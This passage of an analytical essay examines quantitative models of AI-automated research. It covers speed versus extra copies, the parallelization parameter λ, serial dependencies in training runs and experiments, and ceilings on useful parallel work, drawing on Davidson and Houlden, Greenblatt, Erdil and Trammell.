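The first version of this check gave an even lower figure, 1.5. Another participant noticed that Davidson had taken the wrong number from the survey. He had used 2.5, the estimated gain from replacing a real laboratory's staff with top researchers. Because a real laboratory already employs some top researchers, he should have used the estimate for an imaginary laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers, which was 6.25. Davidson accepted the correction, which raised the result to 2.2.

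Davidson called the remaining difference "fairly big" and said that he may have given too much weight to gains in ability. The difference is large enough to affect whether progress accelerates. With a *p* of 0.3, a 2.2-fold speed-up makes each doubling of training efficiency worth about 1.1 doublings of copies, rather than the 2 assumed in the main estimate. Using 1.1 lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.7. If the half-doubling from needing less compute to run the models is added, *r* is just under 1.

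The figure of 2.2 may be too low. Greenblatt's guess assumes that developers use part of the extra effective compute for more copies and faster thinking, so ability would improve more if they used all of it to make AI smarter. The participant who found the mistake thought that 4 would still fall within a reasonable 90% range. Davidson also objected that the lower figure seemed to make doubling effective training compute less useful than doubling the number of copies, which he thought was wrong. The uncorrected figure does have this effect at a *p* of 0.3, where doubling effective compute gives a 13% speed-up and doubling the number of copies gives 23%. With the corrected figure, doubling effective compute gives 27%, slightly more than doubling the number of copies.

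His other reason was that the survey compared median researchers with top ones. A comparison between the tenth-best researcher and the best might show a similar speed-up over a much smaller difference in ability, because the best researcher has no equal who could have found the same ideas first. That would support a higher value for gains in ability, and so a higher *r*. It would also mean that steps in ability become more valuable towards the top, which contradicts the assumption of equal steps that the cancellation depends on.

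## Is a faster researcher worth more than several extra ones?

When AI takes over research in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra speed accelerates software progress more than the extra researchers do. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^(αλ), which is 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^α, which is 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes produce a 15-fold speed-up, one of their estimates of the initial jump.

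Having 30 times as many researchers and having researchers who think 30 times as fast both mean 30 times as much thinking per day. The exponents differ because λ, the discount for duplicated work, applies to extra researchers but not to faster ones. On these numbers, progress would be 7.7 times as fast with the extra researchers and 30 times as fast with the extra speed. It would take about 290 researchers of ordinary speed to match one who thinks 30 times as fast.

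There is good reason to value one faster researcher above several extra ones. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can do, one after another, the jobs that 30 colleagues would do side by side, without explaining anything to anyone or repeating a colleague's work. The fast researcher can also finish a long chain of reasoning in a thirtieth of the time, which 30 colleagues cannot do because each step needs the result of the one before. Members of a group may have different ideas, but this advantage is smaller for copies of a single AI system than for people.

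After the initial jump, the model does not represent speed separately. Anything entered as a doubling of labour raises the pace by 23%, whereas a doubling of thinking speed should raise it by 41%. The definition of the software level solves this in principle, because with a λ of 0.6, doubling the speed would count as having 3.2 times as many copies. But Davidson and Houlden do not make this conversion when they estimate *r*. They account for faster thinking only as part of their 1.45-fold increase for improvements made after the main training run.

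### How much are extra researchers worth?

The value of speed relative to numbers depends entirely on λ, and there is little evidence about what λ is. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used 0.7, and he and Houlden use 0.6. In an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson preferred 0.4 and said there might be evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt's middle estimate was about 0.55.

In that exchange, Greenblatt argued for measuring research labour by how fast employees work rather than by how many there are. He granted that one can always convert between the two units, but he preferred speed because AI developers really can make their workers faster, and because a headcount doesn't distinguish parallel work from sequential work. With a λ of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers gives only about 1.6 times as much labour in his unit.

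Greenblatt's unit also makes it easier to judge whether a value of λ is plausible. The table shows how fast one average researcher would have to think to match a group of average researchers.

| λ | Speed needed to match 10 researchers | Speed needed to match 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 63 times |
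| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times |

Greenblatt found the second row hard to accept over the full range, because it implies that a single average researcher thinking 16 times as fast could replace a thousand-person research staff at OpenAI. The same λ seemed reasonable to him for a smaller change, in which 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 who think 2.5 times as fast. He suspected that he and Davidson meant different quantities, and that Davidson's λ included the slowdown from limited computing hardware. If so, Davidson's 0.4 is closer in meaning to *p*, which is 0.3 in the later model, than to the later λ of 0.6.

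Both of Greenblatt's intuitions could be right if λ falls as a group grows. Suppose λ were 0.9 between one researcher and ten, 0.7 between ten and 100, and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. A thousand researchers would then match one researcher who thinks 100 times as fast, which is much easier to believe than 16. But the tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 would still equal only a 2.5-fold increase in speed.

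A constant λ is therefore a reasonable approximation for a laboratory that doubles or triples its staff. But takeoff models apply it while the number of equivalent copies grows by a factor of billions, and Trammell's objection that there may be a hard limit on parallel work applies to that larger range. If λ falls as the workforce grows, these models overstate the value of the later copies and understate how many copies a gain in speed is worth. Doubling the speed is as good as having 3.2 times as many copies at a λ of 0.6, 5.7 times as many at 0.4, and 32 times as many at 0.2.

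### What if part of each gain comes as speed?

A simple extension of the equations shows how much this could matter. Davidson and Houlden do not make this calculation, and it is only an illustration based on their middle values. Suppose that each software improvement increases the total amount of thinking the hardware can do, and that a share *s* of the increase comes as speed and the rest as extra copies. The shares are logarithmic, so if *s* is one half, a fourfold increase means twice as many copies that each think twice as fast. The speed part escapes the λ discount, which gives

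r = α[s + λ(1 − s)]/β

If *s* is zero, this is the original formula, and *r* is 1.2. The table shows what happens as *s* rises. Its last two columns use the median run's values for everything except *r*.

| Share of each gain taken as speed | *r* | Doublings needed to double the pace, at the initial rate of acceleration | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 20 | 4.4 |
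| One sixth | 1.33 | 12 | 5.6 |
| One half | 1.6 | 7 | 7.9 |
| All | 2.0 | 4 | 9.4 |

If half of each gain came as speed rather than extra copies, the acceleration would be three times as steep at the start, and the first year would bring almost twice as much progress. The model would then underestimate the pace of progress. Its assumption that extra copies help without limit causes the opposite error.

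These figures probably overstate the effect, because the *r* of 1.2 already includes some allowance for speed. If the 1.45-fold increase mostly represents faster thinking, the formula counts part of the benefit twice. Faster thinking also does not speed up experiments, and an α of 0.5 only partly accounts for this.

The value of β is another weak point. It follows from *r* and *p*, so anyone who changes λ should change β with it, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. If λ is 0.4, β must fall to about 0.17 to keep the original *r* at 1.2. Taking half of each gain as speed then gives an *r* of 2.1, compared with 1.6 before.

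A lower λ can make acceleration more likely, even though it makes extra researchers less useful. Davidson reached the same conclusion in his exchange with Greenblatt. If λ is low, growth in the human workforce added less to past research than the headcount suggests, so each unit of useful labour must have produced more progress. AI labour also gets that higher return, and a low λ does not reduce the part of that labour that comes from speed.

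### Greenblatt's split

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the thinking speed, and more able researchers. His median forecast for the first year after full automation is a millionfold increase, which would compound to about 1,000 times the copies and 4 times the speed. Davidson and Houlden quote this split.

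Leaving ability aside, speed accounts for about a sixth of the increase in the amount of thinking. In the illustration, *r* is then 1.33 instead of 1.2, a fairly small change. A fourfold gain in speed doubles the pace of research, whereas the same gain counted as extra copies would raise it by about half. If Greenblatt is right, a model that treats speed as extra copies underestimates the pace by a factor of only 1.3 after a millionfold gain in effective compute, before any compounding.

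Speed matters more at the starting point. Greenblatt expects the first fully automated laboratory to run the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each at 50 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as a million people, but he compares them to a million researchers who can merge in groups of 50, each group becoming one person who thinks 50 times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's values of α and λ, research would go 2.2 times as fast as with a million separate researchers. After the millionfold gain, Greenblatt's laboratory has 20 million AI researchers at 200 times human speed.

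Generating text faster accounts for only a factor of 5 in the initial 50. Another factor of 3 comes from working at all hours without tiring, 2 from better coordination, and 2 from varying how much computation each problem gets and handing some of the work to a cheaper, faster model. These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50 in case he is too optimistic. Most of this advantage is already present at the start, and an AI system that already works at all hours cannot gain that factor of 3 again.

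Greenblatt presents the split as one of many choices developers could make. He doubts they would put all their gains into intelligence, because some tasks benefit more from extra workers than from smarter ones. Developers would also need shorter training runs to fit enough generations of AI into a year, which favours smaller and faster models.

### What speed costs on fixed chips

A laboratory cannot choose the speed and number of its AI researchers independently, because both depend on the same chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out this trade-off for inference (running a trained model).

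A language model produces text one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. This reading takes the same time for one request as for many, so operators process requests in batches. In Erdil's simplest case, with a single chip, each token takes as long as the slower of the two steps, reading or arithmetic, and only the arithmetic time grows with the size of the batch. On the Nvidia H100, the chip he uses in most of his examples, the two take equally long at about 300 requests. A smaller batch leaves capacity unused without speeding up any request, and a larger one slows every request without increasing the chip's total output.

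To make each request faster, an operator has to spread the model over several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes time however little data it involves. Smaller batches reduce the data exchanged but leave more of the hardware idle. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, so more spending can't raise the speed indefinitely.

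Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, show how many parallel copies must be given up to run one copy at top speed. At the setting he considers efficient, 8 chips serve 58 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, which takes 48 chips working on a single request. At the efficient setting, those 48 chips could have run about 350 copies. With a λ of 0.6, 350 copies are as useful as one copy at 34 times the speed, so using the chips to double one copy's speed would be far less useful.

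More moderate trades of copies for speed can be worthwhile, and AI companies now sell them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast as its standard mode for twice the price per token. If prices reflect hardware use, a laboratory that switched to fast mode would get half as many tokens from its chips. At full speed, each copy would use tokens 2.5 times as fast, so the laboratory could run only a fifth as many copies. With a λ of 0.6, they would supply 95% as much useful labour as before. The switch increases useful labour if λ is below 0.57, and the gain is 31% with a λ of 0.4.

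The terms were much worse at the start of 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that the first fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 also offered 2.5 times the speed, but at six times the normal price. A laboratory paying that rate would have kept only a fifteenth of its copies, and the trade would have been worthwhile only if λ was below 0.34. These calculations use prices as a rough guide to hardware costs, although prices include profit margins and the two offers are for different models. Anthropic says only that its fast mode is the same model in a different configuration. Goedecke infers that it uses small batches.

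Software improvements can make the trade easier. Erdil finds that the speed of a conventional model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. If researchers get the same performance from a model a quarter of the size, it runs about twice as fast. It also needs about a quarter as much computation per token, so the same chips can run about twice as many copies at the higher speed. Total output rises about fourfold, and in terms of the illustration, half of this gain is speed because speed and the number of copies each double.

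Speculative decoding mainly increases speed. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than writing them one by one. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed for about the same cost per token. Half as many copies then run twice as fast, so the total amount of thinking stays the same, but counting only the copies would show a loss. With an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, research would still speed up by 15%.

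Specialised chips can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. It uses hardware from the chip maker Cerebras, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of ordinary chips could not get the same speed by rearranging its batches.

OpenAI also uses the service in its own research to search, query data and pull together information. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI said that teams that might normally run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could instead complete several rounds in a working day. A faster model can do this when the team is waiting for the model, but a faster researcher would not shorten a training run that takes a week.

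## Which parts of AI research have to happen one after another?

A training run can take weeks because each of its steps starts from the result of the one before. Whole research projects have a similar structure. Suppose a team wants to try out a new training method and has enough chips to run three small tests at once. Its plan might be:

write the code (2 days) → run three small tests side by side (3 days) → compare the results (1 day) → train a larger model (7 days) → evaluate it (1 day)

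These seven tasks would take 20 days if done one at a time. Running the tests in parallel shortens the project to 14 days. The longest chain of dependent tasks has five steps and takes all 14 of those days, so extra people and chips will not shorten the project further if the team cannot split any task. The length of this chain is the project's serial depth.

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, expresses the limit as a formula. If a share *f* of a project's time can't be divided among workers, *n* workers finish it 1/(f + (1 − f)/n) times as fast as one worker. For example, if a project would take one person ten weeks and two of those weeks can't be divided, ten workers need 2.8 weeks and a hundred need just over two. No number of workers can finish it more than five times as fast as one person.

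This is very different from the rule in the takeoff models, which has no maximum.

| Workers | Speed-up if a fifth of the time is indivisible | Speed-up with a λ of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 4,000 |

The two rules predict similar speed-ups for up to ten workers, so it would be hard to tell them apart using data from a field that grew less than tenfold. At a million workers, their predictions differ by a factor of 800. But Amdahl's law treats the two weeks of work that can't be divided as fixed. If better software cut them to one week, the maximum speed-up would rise from 5 to 10.

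### Chains of reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, so no copy can write the end of an argument before its beginning, no matter how many copies a lab runs.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate the difference with sudoku, where many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, but not the hard one, where each square depends on others.

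Their formal argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They call a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and inherently serial if no such circuit can. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the problem is, so a single pass through it cannot solve inherently serial problems in general. Widening the layers does not help unless they become exponentially wide, which is impractical. A model can overcome this limit by writing out its intermediate steps and reading them back (chain of thought), because the number of passes then grows with the length of the text.

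The argument assumes that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge on a companion web page that it is "a belief, not a theorem". *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that doesn't need this assumption. They proved that a transformer with *L* layers fails at a task with *L* dependent steps once the problem is large enough relative to the amount of information its layers can carry. For the theorem to apply to a two-layer network with a carrying capacity of 1,000 in the theorem's units, the problem size would have to be about 10^768. The theorem therefore explains why written steps might help, but it can't be used to predict when a real model will fail.

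Even if the assumption is true, it applies only to the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. The theory also describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a formal problem. AI research has no such size, so a forecaster cannot use the theory to determine whether a year of research contains a chain of ten dependent experiments or ten thousand.

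Experiments with language models show that the value of serial reasoning depends on the task. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found problems about connections in a network where one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that, on a long task executed step by step, a majority vote among parallel answers did not match a single chain of thought that used the same number of tokens. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which parallel sampling was highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The evidence on mathematics is mixed, however, because Liu and colleagues cite results from four benchmarks in which longer chains consistently beat majority voting.

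Reasoning is unlikely to be the slowest step in AI research at present. At 61 tokens a second, Erdil's efficient setting for Llama 3.1 405B, a million-token chain of reasoning takes about four and a half hours. At the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's fastest service, it takes 22 minutes. A project may need many such chains in sequence, but it may also have to wait days or weeks for a training run.

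### Steps in a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps, each using a new batch of examples. The steps have to happen one after another, because each starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Extra chips can shorten the run by processing larger batches, so that fewer steps are needed, or by finishing each step sooner.

Larger batches help because a small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best adjustment. When the noise is large, one step with twice as many examples achieves about as much as two ordinary steps. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again uses twice the computation for almost no gain. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with the equation

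(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and *E* is the number of examples processed. S_min and E_min are their smallest possible values, and no single run can achieve both. The critical batch size, E_min divided by S_min, is roughly the point beyond which larger batches save too few steps to justify the extra examples they process.

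| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

If each step takes the same time, moving from the first row to the second makes the run 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times as much computation. Moving from the second row to the third makes it only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much computation. With hardware fixed, a laboratory has to take the extra computation from other experiments.

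McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks and found that it predicted the largest useful batch size, or critical batch size, to within about a factor of ten. This size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size for language models grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. A hundred times as much data therefore allows batches ten times as large, but the run still needs ten times as many steps. Their largest models had only a few billion parameters, so applying the rule to leading models is an extrapolation.

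The 2018 equation implies that the most data-efficient batch is a single example, but in practice very small batches make language models worse. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, avoids this problem with a formula in which too few steps and too small a batch each add a separate error. The error from too few steps remains however large the batch is. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that diffusion models, which generate text by a different method, need a minimum number of steps to reach a given performance. These minimums apply to a model of fixed size. A larger model can reach the same performance in fewer steps, but each step requires more computation.

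Each step of a training run has a minimum duration, because the calculation has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again, and every layer adds a delay (latency) while chips start their calculations and exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put this delay at about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a layer. Their typical model has 100 blocks of layers, with two multiplications per block in each direction, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, training on 20 trillion tokens takes 5 million steps. These steps have to happen one after another, so the run takes at least five hours, however many chips are used.

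Real runs take much longer because the arithmetic takes time. At the time of the paper, a typical multiplication in a large training run took 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times the minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that for a three-month run, moving data between and within chips would begin to waste much of the hardware's capacity at around 2×10^28 operations, and latency would make runs beyond about 2×10^31 operations impossible. They warn that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

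These limits are much tighter for shorter runs. In their formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, if batch size and the number of layers stay the same. A run of 10^28 operations, the size that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first fully automated AI researcher, would take at least two days with unlimited chips, and about two months if the chips had to be kept busy.

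If better software reduced the computation for this model a hundredfold, by achieving the same results with a smaller model and less data, chips that needed three months for the original run could in principle finish the new one in a day. But by the same formula, the shortest efficient run is about six days, so the laboratory would have to train about seven such models side by side to avoid wasting capacity. Beyond a certain point, then, more efficient training on the same chips allows more experiments at once rather than faster ones.

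### Experiments that need earlier results

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much research has to happen in sequence. He described time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another, and suggested "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the transistor's inventors needed someone else to have discovered electricity first.

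One of Yudkowsky's examples was the chip maker Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research. Intel could have doubled its research staff, with some difficulty, to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, but it had not. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that build on current ones. This is weak evidence because there are other possible explanations. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Extra researchers might also have duplicated each other's work.

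Yudkowsky makes a more useful observation about opening hours. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, researchers who never slept would speed it up, so its progress must depend more on their thinking than on its instruments. Astronomers and high-energy physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their equipment, so thinking faster might not speed up their work. AI research includes both kinds of work, since programming stops when people go home but training runs continue overnight.

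Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) contains the interviews behind the estimate that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster if each researcher were replaced with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most of the interviewed researchers said the main remaining limit was how long experiments take to run. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2 would mean that half of all research time goes to work the extra labour cannot shorten, and a speed-up of 20 would mean about a twentieth does.

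*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* gives a guess at the top of that range. A company with 50 times as much serial time, 50 times as many employees, and only world-class researchers would make progress about 20 times as fast.

Neither source separates serial depth from a shortage of hardware. One of the interviewed researchers described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. More chips would clear that backlog, but a team still could not start an experiment whose design depends on an unfinished one. Phil Trammell draws this distinction in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). More computation allows a laboratory to run more streams of experiments at once, but shortening each stream requires better technology, such as faster chips. His example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers, however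 many there were, could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

A laboratory with spare chips can avoid some waiting by running follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. The laboratory could complete three rounds at once by running all 13 experiments it might need. Ten rounds would take 29,524 experiments. Each further round roughly triples the number, so this works only for short chains. Trammell considers the extreme case of trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) versions, far too many to store or test.

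### What can software shorten, and what needs faster chips?

Yudkowsky did not expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion, partly because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. But he thought it very plausible that an AI designed by people would at first think in far more serial steps than it needed. Better algorithms could then make it think much faster, either gradually or all at once.

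For language models, this would mean reaching the same conclusion in fewer tokens, or replacing some of the written reasoning with latent thought, in which a model repeats its internal calculations without producing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that latent thought can carry out parallel computations efficiently, while written reasoning works better for some tasks that use randomness, such as approximate counting. If a model needs half as many tokens, its reasoning takes half as long on the same chips, but the time each token takes depends partly on the speed of the chips.

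Better algorithms may reduce delays in training more than better hardware can. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better chips and connections could reduce latency by a factor of ten at most without a major change in technology. A tenfold reduction would make the largest possible training run about 100 times as large. The alternative is to find methods that work with larger batches, or with models that have fewer but wider layers. In their formulas, doubling the batch size has the same effect as halving the latency.

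How much this could achieve depends on how fast useful batch sizes grow. In their main scenario, the batch grows with the sixth root of training computation. When they used a faster rule from the AI company DeepSeek, close to the cube root, hardware began to go to waste at 3×10^33 operations instead of 2×10^28. They consider this rather optimistic. The later measurements by Bergsma and colleagues imply about the fourth root, if developers increase data and model size in equal proportion.

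Researchers interviewed by Forethought suggested that a laboratory could also change its experiments by stopping unpromising runs early, removing subtle bugs and testing ideas on smaller models. The time it takes to write the code often limits small tests, so AI could speed them up considerably. But small tests don't help when a technique works only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

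Researchers can sometimes avoid sequential work by answering an easier question. Liu and colleagues point out that a computer has to work through collisions one after another to predict where every particle in a room will be in ten seconds, but it can predict the temperature and pressure without following any particle. Likewise, an AI researcher who only needs to know which of two training methods is better may not have to finish either training run.

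In the 14-day project at the start of this section, people spend four days writing code, comparing results and evaluating the model, and the chips run tests and training for ten days. AI researchers who work 30 times as fast would reduce the four days to about three hours, but the project would still take just over ten days. If they also found a way to stop the small tests after one day and train the larger model in half as many steps, the project would take a little over four and a half days on the same chips. Neither Amdahl's law with a fixed indivisible share nor a constant λ accounts for this second gain. Its size depends on how quickly researchers can keep finding ways to shorten the sequential work, and there is no historical estimate of that rate comparable to the estimates of *r*.

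## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once?

In the copy models, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With a λ of 0.6, making progress 100 times as fast takes about 2,200 times as many researchers. With a λ of 0.2, it takes ten billion times as many. Trammell objects to the lack of a limit and has built a model with a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time.

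His argument starts from a difference between production and research. A manufacturer who doubles the workers, machines, land and materials can make at least twice as many robots by doing everything twice. Doubling a laboratory's staff and equipment may not double its research progress, because both halves might invent the same algorithm. The second invention would add almost nothing, since anyone can use an idea any number of times once it exists. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

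A made-up example shows how this could produce a ceiling. Suppose a field has 100 promising projects, and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover between nine and ten different projects on average, a hundred will cover 63, and a thousand will cover practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the useful work by 6.6, and the next by only 1.6. A manager who assigned the projects could get all 100 done with a hundred people, but the other nine hundred would have to wait until finished projects led to new ones.

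Trammell gives the name "parallelization technology" to whatever determines how much research effort a field can absorb at once. In his model,

effective research = min(raw research input, parallelization technology)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Raw research input is the supply of researchers and equipment. As long as it is the scarcer of the two, the model behaves like Jones's. Once it passes the ceiling, more of it achieves nothing. (In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero.)

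The limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once can rise. In one of Trammell's examples, a robot manufacturer with an accurate enough simulator of its production line could test many changes at once instead of trying them in turn on the factory floor. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can productively use more computation at a time. He therefore does not argue for a fixed physical limit on the speed of progress. Engineers with much better robots, for example, might rebuild the factory far more quickly.

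Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved quickly enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter constraint. If he is right, historical estimates of λ come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered, so forecasters can't use them to work out where it is. Automation could make the ceiling matter by multiplying the number of researchers much faster than any field has had to absorb them before.

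### How fast does the ceiling have to rise?

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the ceiling never limits research, and the copy models' results hold. If it improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than what he calls "the technological frontier", an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

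An explosion on fixed hardware therefore requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer enough. To predict one, forecasters would also need to know how fast the ceiling rises.

Davidson and Houlden's equations can show roughly what this would require. The calculation is an illustration and not Trammell's own. Suppose the number of copies that can usefully work at once grows as S^φ. If φ (phi) is 1, the ceiling doubles whenever the software level doubles, and so keeps pace with the AI workforce. If φ is 0.5, software has to improve fourfold for the ceiling to double. Once the laboratory has more copies than it can use, useful labour grows as S^φ instead of S, and the growth rate of software becomes

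growth rate = K S^(pφ − β)

Progress now accelerates only if φ is greater than β/*p*, or 1/*r*. With a β of 0.25 and a *p* of 0.3, the threshold is 0.83. Growth is steady at that value and slows down below it. If φ is 0.9, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 98.6% as long as the last, compared with 96.6% when the ceiling keeps pace. If the ceiling applied from the start and *r* stayed constant, infinitely many doublings would take 27 months instead of 11.

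(This differs slightly from Trammell's wording. In Davidson and Houlden's equations the workforce and the software level grow at the same rate, so nothing can grow faster than one and more slowly than the other. The slower explosion occurs here when the ceiling rises more slowly than the workforce but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.)

With a threshold of 0.83, the ceiling on how many copies can usefully work must rise more than 100,000-fold while the number of copies grows a millionfold. A higher *r* lowers the threshold. At 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it is 0.28, and a 50-fold rise in the ceiling would be enough for the same growth in copies. But in their model *r* falls as software improves, so the threshold rises. In the median run it reaches 1 after about 15 doublings, when progress stops accelerating even without a ceiling.

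*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same threshold by modelling a laboratory that moves a growing share of its automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety or oversight. With the paper's parameter values, which correspond to an *r* of about 1.39, the explosion turns into ordinary exponential growth if the diverted share reaches 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Copies that repeat each other's experiments have the same effect in the equations as copies moved to safety research.

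The paper also finds that diverting a constant share of the workforce only delays the explosion. Similarly, a laboratory that always wastes half its effort through poor coordination, however large it gets, still reaches an explosion, but later. Waste prevents an explosion only if the wasted share keeps growing as the laboratory adds copies.

### What the ceiling does to the first year

Most forecasters care less about whether progress explodes in the mathematical sense than about how much would happen in a year. The table applies the same illustration to Davidson and Houlden's median run, including the gradual fall in *r*. Each column assumes a different ratio of copies the laboratory could use to copies it has at the moment of full automation. Each entry is the number of years of AI progress, at the recent rate, that would happen in the first year. With no ceiling, the figure is 4.4.

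| How the ceiling grows | No spare room at the start | Room for 10 times as many copies | Room for 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (φ = 0) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| As the square root of software (φ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Almost as fast as software (φ = 0.9) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

With a φ of 0.5, far below the threshold for an explosion, the first year still produces between 2 and 3.8 years of progress, because the initial eightfold jump in speed contributes so much to the median run. The ceiling would matter more in runs with a high *r*, where most of the progress comes from acceleration.

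The eightfold jump assumed in the table may be too large. Part of it comes from having 30 times as many researchers, and a laboratory that could not find useful work for that many at once would get a smaller jump.

### Are AI researchers easier to coordinate than people?

Besides the serial depth of experiments, Trammell describes the difficulty of coordinating thought as a limit on parallel work. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their work.

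He expects AI researchers to have large advantages here. A new copy can start with the same trained parameters and background information as existing copies, so it does not need years of education or time to settle in. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and other results in a form that each can read immediately. AIs presumably won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor, and some growth models suggest that retaining researchers in this way would help technological progress a great deal.

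These advantages could produce a large jump in the ceiling when AI takes over from people. Trammell stresses that even a large jump leaves a ceiling. In the illustration, if φ is 0.5 and the laboratory starts with room for 1,000 times as many copies, it reaches the ceiling once software has improved a millionfold. That is about 20 doublings, or six months into the median run. From then on, coordination holds back progress just as it would have without the jump. A jump ten times as large would delay that point until software had improved 100 million-fold, but it would not raise φ. To keep raising the ceiling, researchers have to keep inventing better ways to work together, which is itself a research problem that they can't divide without limit.

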